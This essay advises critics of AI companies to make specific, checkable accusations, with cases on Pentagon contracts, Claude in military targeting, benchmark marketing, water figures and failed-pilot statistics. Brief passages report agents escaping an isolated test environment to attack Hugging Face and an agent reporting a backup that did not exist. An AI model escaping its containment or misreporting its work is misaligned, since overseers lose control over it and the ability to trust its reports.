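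Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it allow use for "all lawful purposes". Officials said that they had no plans for either use and that a contractor should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government may legally buy.

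When Anthropic held to its refusal on 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order that excluded Anthropic from defence contracts. Neither ruling was final, and Anthropic had meanwhile lost Pentagon business because it kept its two limits.

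OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman soon admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance. If a contract allows every lawful use, its protection against surveillance depends heavily on what the law already forbids.

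On 28 February, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian authorities say it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Washington Post reported in March that the US military was using Claude in the campaign to suggest and rank targets, through Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Some critics concluded that Claude had helped to choose the school.

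The published reports don't establish that. According to the New York Times, a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated information that still showed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that humans, not AI, were at fault. They may have had reasons to protect the system, and the military hasn't published its records of how Maven handled the target.

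Software could still have contributed without choosing the school, by making it possible to attack more targets than people could check. Suppose 20 officers each work 12 hours to review 1,000 proposed targets:

20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 14 minutes per target

That may be enough to confirm a set of coordinates, but not to find out that a building became a school ten years ago. An inquiry should therefore establish what Claude produced, how long people spent on the target, and whether anyone looked at a recent photograph.

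The military is responsible for whom it attacks, but its suppliers keep some control because they can withdraw their services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, but only after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers.

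## How can a critic make the strongest case?

A critic makes the strongest case by accusing a named company of a particular act and using figures that a reader can check. Some well-known critics of AI companies have damaged good complaints by getting a figure wrong. Bender and Hanna instead mock the companies' claims and refuse to use their vocabulary, which has won them an audience but, by Hanna's own account, has gone badly with lawmakers.

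### "It isn't AI, it's autocomplete, so it's a con"

Saying "it isn't AI" is a claim about a word, calling it "autocomplete" describes how the software works, and calling it a "con" accuses somebody of cheating. The accusation doesn't follow from the other two claims, because phone keyboards have offered autocomplete for years without deceiving users, and a seller could lie about a machine that really was intelligent.

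A company can easily answer the first two parts. Researchers have used the name since the 1950s, several laws define it, and software that predicts text has disproved the unit-distance conjecture. The company can ignore the charge of a con until somebody identifies a false statement. A critic could identify one like this:

In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Chatbot Arena rank of a version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked far lower on the same leaderboard. A company should advertise the performance of the product it supplies, so Meta should publish both ranks together and say how many versions it tested first.

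Removing the word "autocomplete" doesn't weaken the critic's case. Meta can still reply that it labelled the entry as experimental, so the dispute would be about whether developers noticed and understood the label.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked a similarly narrow question in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* Google could answer it with its own records, whatever anyone thinks about machine intelligence.

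### "They say safety but it's all marketing"

The word at issue here is "safety", which can mean filters against weapons advice, protection for suicidal users or keeping agents inside a test. "All" makes the complaint easy to rebut, because a company needs only one costly precaution as a counterexample. OpenAI can point to the finished model it shelved in September 2026, and Anthropic to the training run it put off in November. It is safer to compare one statement about safety with what happened:

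> In July 2026 OpenAI described the test environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face as "highly isolated". In late May, one of its own teams had seen agents reach the internet. The evidence for this is in OpenAI's July and August accounts. A company that describes its safety controls to the public should include the failures its staff already know about. OpenAI should let an outside investigator examine the May warnings and managers' response to them, and publish the findings.

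OpenAI could answer that the people who wrote the July statement didn't know about the warnings, and that it corrected the record within weeks. That may be true, but the complaint doesn't accuse anyone of lying. If the warnings never reached the people who needed them, an outside investigation would be even more useful.

A critic can state some safety complaints in one sentence. For example, Mistral promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and it still hasn't.

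### "AI is a monopoly"

"AI" covers chips, data centres, models and applications, and "monopoly" means a single seller in everyday speech. A company that sells models can reply that the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year and that the lead changes hands every few months. Nvidia would find it harder to give that answer about chips, so the critic has to choose a market:

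In late 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's rules to stop other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through its business tools, while keeping its own assistant in the app. European law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position by shutting out rivals. A critic can document the change by comparing the old and new rules, and could use the rivals' user numbers to measure its effect. The European Commission should require Meta to admit rivals on fair terms, with any fee based on the cost of carrying their messages.

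Meta says the chatbots strained a system built for other purposes, and it could also deny that it dominates messaging. The critic would need evidence on both points, but would no longer have to prove that anyone has a monopoly on AI, which would probably be impossible.

### A water figure that was 1,000 times too high

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, challenged the comparison. Hao (2025) found that a government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. The corrected comparison is:

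data centre: 169 litres a second ≈ 5.33 billion litres a year

residents in 2019: 5.10 billion litres

5.33 ÷ 5.10 ≈ 1.045

A quick check would have revealed the problem. If Cerrillos's 88,000 residents had used only 5.1 million litres a year, each would have used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water. Hao accepts responsibility for not checking.

The corrected book says the data centre could use more water than all the residents, which is still a serious complaint. Masley puts the real figure at about 0.22 times the city's use. Hao used the maximum Google would have been allowed to draw, because researchers don't agree on how much to reduce that figure and companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked for a 48% increase in the limit at three data centres in Aragon, Spain. Hao's number is a reasonable ceiling but probably too high as a forecast.

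Hao also changed "consume" to "use" in an estimate of AI's worldwide water demand. A power station that takes water from a river and returns most of it uses all of that water but consumes only the part it doesn't return.

Hao published her arithmetic and thanked Masley, which is how a critic should handle a mistake. But WIRED still reported the error, in a story that Undark (2025) republished. By July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) was presenting Masley as the most influential debunker of data-centre myths. People in Cerrillos had opposed the project for years, and an exaggerated figure makes it easier to dismiss them.

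### "95% of AI pilots fail"

This statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report drew on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses collected at conferences. It found that about 5% of custom AI tools for businesses reached production, and its summary separately stated that about 95% of organisations saw no measurable return. Zava (2026) tried to reconstruct the statistic in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* and could not.

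Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, found no support for the second claim in the report. The report counted a tool as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a little money would have counted as a failure. Werbach adds that the report's weakness is not evidence that the projects succeed.

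A headline in September 2026 made a similar mistake. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) misstates the result of a survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 25% of them said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. Suppose four companies each run ten pilots, and one moves six into production while the others move three each:

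companies that reached 40%: 1 of 4 = 25%

pilots that reached production: 15 of 40 ≈ 38%

S&P Global (2025) gives critics a better figure for failed projects. It reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42%, and that 46% of companies saw no strong benefit for any single objective. These findings support a complaint about overselling. But companies run trials partly to find out what doesn't work, so an abandoned trial doesn't prove that anyone was cheated.

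### Limits that the models had already passed

*The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) collects statements by left-wing writers who treat the limits of AI as settled. In December 2025, for example, the novelist Cory Doctorow published a speech calling AI "just a word guessing program". By then AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged, so "just" was badly out of date. In January 2026 Bender listed translating and answering questions among tasks that separate systems perform, although ChatGPT had been doing both for three years.

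Some of Kagan-Kans's other examples are not errors of this kind. *The New Republic* wrote that chatbots cannot "think" or "understand", and no test score can refute that if the magazine meant conscious understanding. His larger claim, that the left has given up its part in the debate, rests mostly on quotations. He cites an OpenAI employee who agrees, but he also names Bernie Sanders as an exception.

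### Corrections that critics won

Critics have also made companies correct themselves, often within weeks.

| Critic | What the critic did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vox, 2024 | Reported that former OpenAI staff could lose shares for criticising the company | OpenAI apologised and released them from the terms |
| Former OpenAI employees and others, 2025 | Objected to the plan to end the nonprofit's control | OpenAI dropped the plan after talks with two attorneys general |
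| Reuters, 2025 | Published Meta's rules on "romantic or sensual" chats with children | Meta removed the examples |
| Authors, 2025 | Pursued Anthropic in court over pirated books | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion |
| The Guardian, 2025 | Reported that an Israeli military unit stored Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's computers | Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services |
| Thomas Bloom, 2025 | Explained that other people had already solved the ten Erdős problems | Someone deleted the OpenAI executive's post |

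Each of these critics had documents, expert knowledge or a legal claim, and accused a company of something specific. None had to show that the software wasn't intelligent. Because the accusations were specific, the corrections were narrow. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but still abandoned its caps on investors' profits, and critics would have had to fight that change separately.

### Critics who accept that the systems are capable

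*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions on a chart by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years. Some of the industry's fiercest critics also take only the potential seriously, but they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Defenders of existing jobs and rules often take only the obstacles seriously.

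Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will change more slowly. For example, a model might find a promising drug that still needs years of clinical trials. An executive who promises rapid cures should explain how the drugs will get through those trials. A critic who mentions the trials should ask whether they could safely be faster.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is compatible with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, because that finding concerned well-specified tasks. The rejected papers may not be good evidence for long, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

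Their preferred defence against AI risks is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. This could let the companies off lightly if hospitals and banks have to pay for protection against the companies' software. A critic who adopts this position should therefore specify who would pay for that protection.

Safety researchers also criticize the companies without belittling the software. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, is more persuasive because METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was low.

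Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, takes his complaints to court. After he learned that companies had trained AI on his work, he helped start the first lawsuits over the practice. He counted 142 such cases in the United States by September 2026 and represents plaintiffs in eight of them, so he has a professional interest in their success. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) finds it plausible that AI could break out of its container, but he thinks science-fiction scenarios don't lead to realistic policies.

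### The case for ridicule and refusal

Bender and Hanna think critics lose something when they accept a company's terms. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that they recommend calling ChatGPT a "conversation simulator" and an image generator a "synthetic media extruding machine". They call their mockery "ridicule as praxis", and Bender says laughing at an absurd claim helps people get used to rejecting it. They also recommend "strategic refusal", which means declining to use the products or supply data for them.

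Critics who refuse the term "AI" are right that accepting a company's terms can concede too much. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders distinguished superintelligence from lesser systems, and a lawmaker who accepted that distinction might have overlooked the chatbots people were already using. Refusing the term also leads to good questions. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender suggests asking what a system automates and what its inputs and outputs are. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal. She would then ask how the system was evaluated, whether that evaluation matches the intended use, and what people can do if the system harms them.

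Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, answer the objection that a hard line puts people off. They suspect that people who say "other people won't listen" often mean that they themselves are uncomfortable. That may be true of some, but it doesn't show whether other people listen. Their advice to distinguish between the technologies sold as AI is more useful. A journalist who uses software to turn scanned pages into text doesn't have to defend chatbots as well.

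Mockery is a less reliable test of whether a claim is true. Bender likes to replace "AI" with "SALAMI", a joke acronym, and ask, "does the SALAMI understand?" That sounds ridiculous, but "Did the SALAMI disprove a conjecture?" also sounds ridiculous, even though an AI system has done so. The replacement test therefore uses a neutral phrase.

Insulting names can also contain accusations. After a librarian at a talk asked Bender for a better term than "data centers", Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, proposed "Job-Annihilating Black Holes". The name is funny, but a reader who doubts that data centres destroy jobs will want evidence.

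### What works with regulators, courts and the public?

A complaint to a regulator needs to identify a product, a claim made about it and a buyer. In May 2025, on the day the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, Hanna told Hendrix that educating policymakers had been "really awful". The Senate later removed the ban, so the outlook was less bleak than it seemed. But a critic who refuses to say "AI" may struggle to use a law like the EU AI Act, which depends on the term.

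Ridicule is of little use in court, where a judge has to decide what a company did and whether the law forbids it. But plain vocabulary can help. A family that sues over a defective chatbot has the same reason as Bender to call it a product instead of a companion with opinions.

Bender and Hanna have done best with the public. Hanna calls that work "very fruitful", and readers told her they had been waiting for a book that put their worries together. This is evidence that the book encourages people who already agree, but not that it converts anyone else. In the National Education Policy Center's *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, Bender describes trying to dissuade someone who made pictures for a role-playing game. Arguments about stolen art, exploited workers and the environment failed, but the argument that every use strengthens the case for building another data centre worked. That argument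 was about consequences and didn't depend on what the software was called.

Refusal is easier for some people than for others. AI Humanist (2026), a newsletter whose writer admires Bender, points out that Bender is a tenured professor, while most employees have to do what their boss asks. Unions can partly solve this problem. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, and Hanna says some union contracts now let workers refuse to use synthetic media. Local campaigns can also refuse, and Bender celebrates organisers in Tucson, Arizona, who blocked a data centre linked to Amazon. Both Republicans and Democrats have joined such opposition. These campaigns need accurate water and electricity figures more than they need a new name for data centres.

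### Naming the product and the task

Critics can ask Bender's questions without adopting her vocabulary. The details matter more than the name, because experiments give little reason to expect that a new name for AI will make people more careful.

| Instead of | A critic could write |
|---|---|
| "AI cut off her benefits" | "The welfare office stopped her payments after a fraud-scoring program flagged her, and no official checked the result" |
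| "AI is drinking our water" | "Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos could draw up to 169 litres a second" |
| "The chatbot lied" | "The agent reported a backup that did not exist" |
| "AI can't be trusted with routine work" | "In a test published in November 2026, five leading models averaged 85.8% when they had to give 16 correct answers in a row" |
| "The AI companies killed the safety law" | "OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it in 2024" |

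A critic should name the vendor, the date and the responsible official wherever possible. A claim about what a model can't do should also include the model's version, because a newer version may be able to do it by the time anyone reads the complaint.
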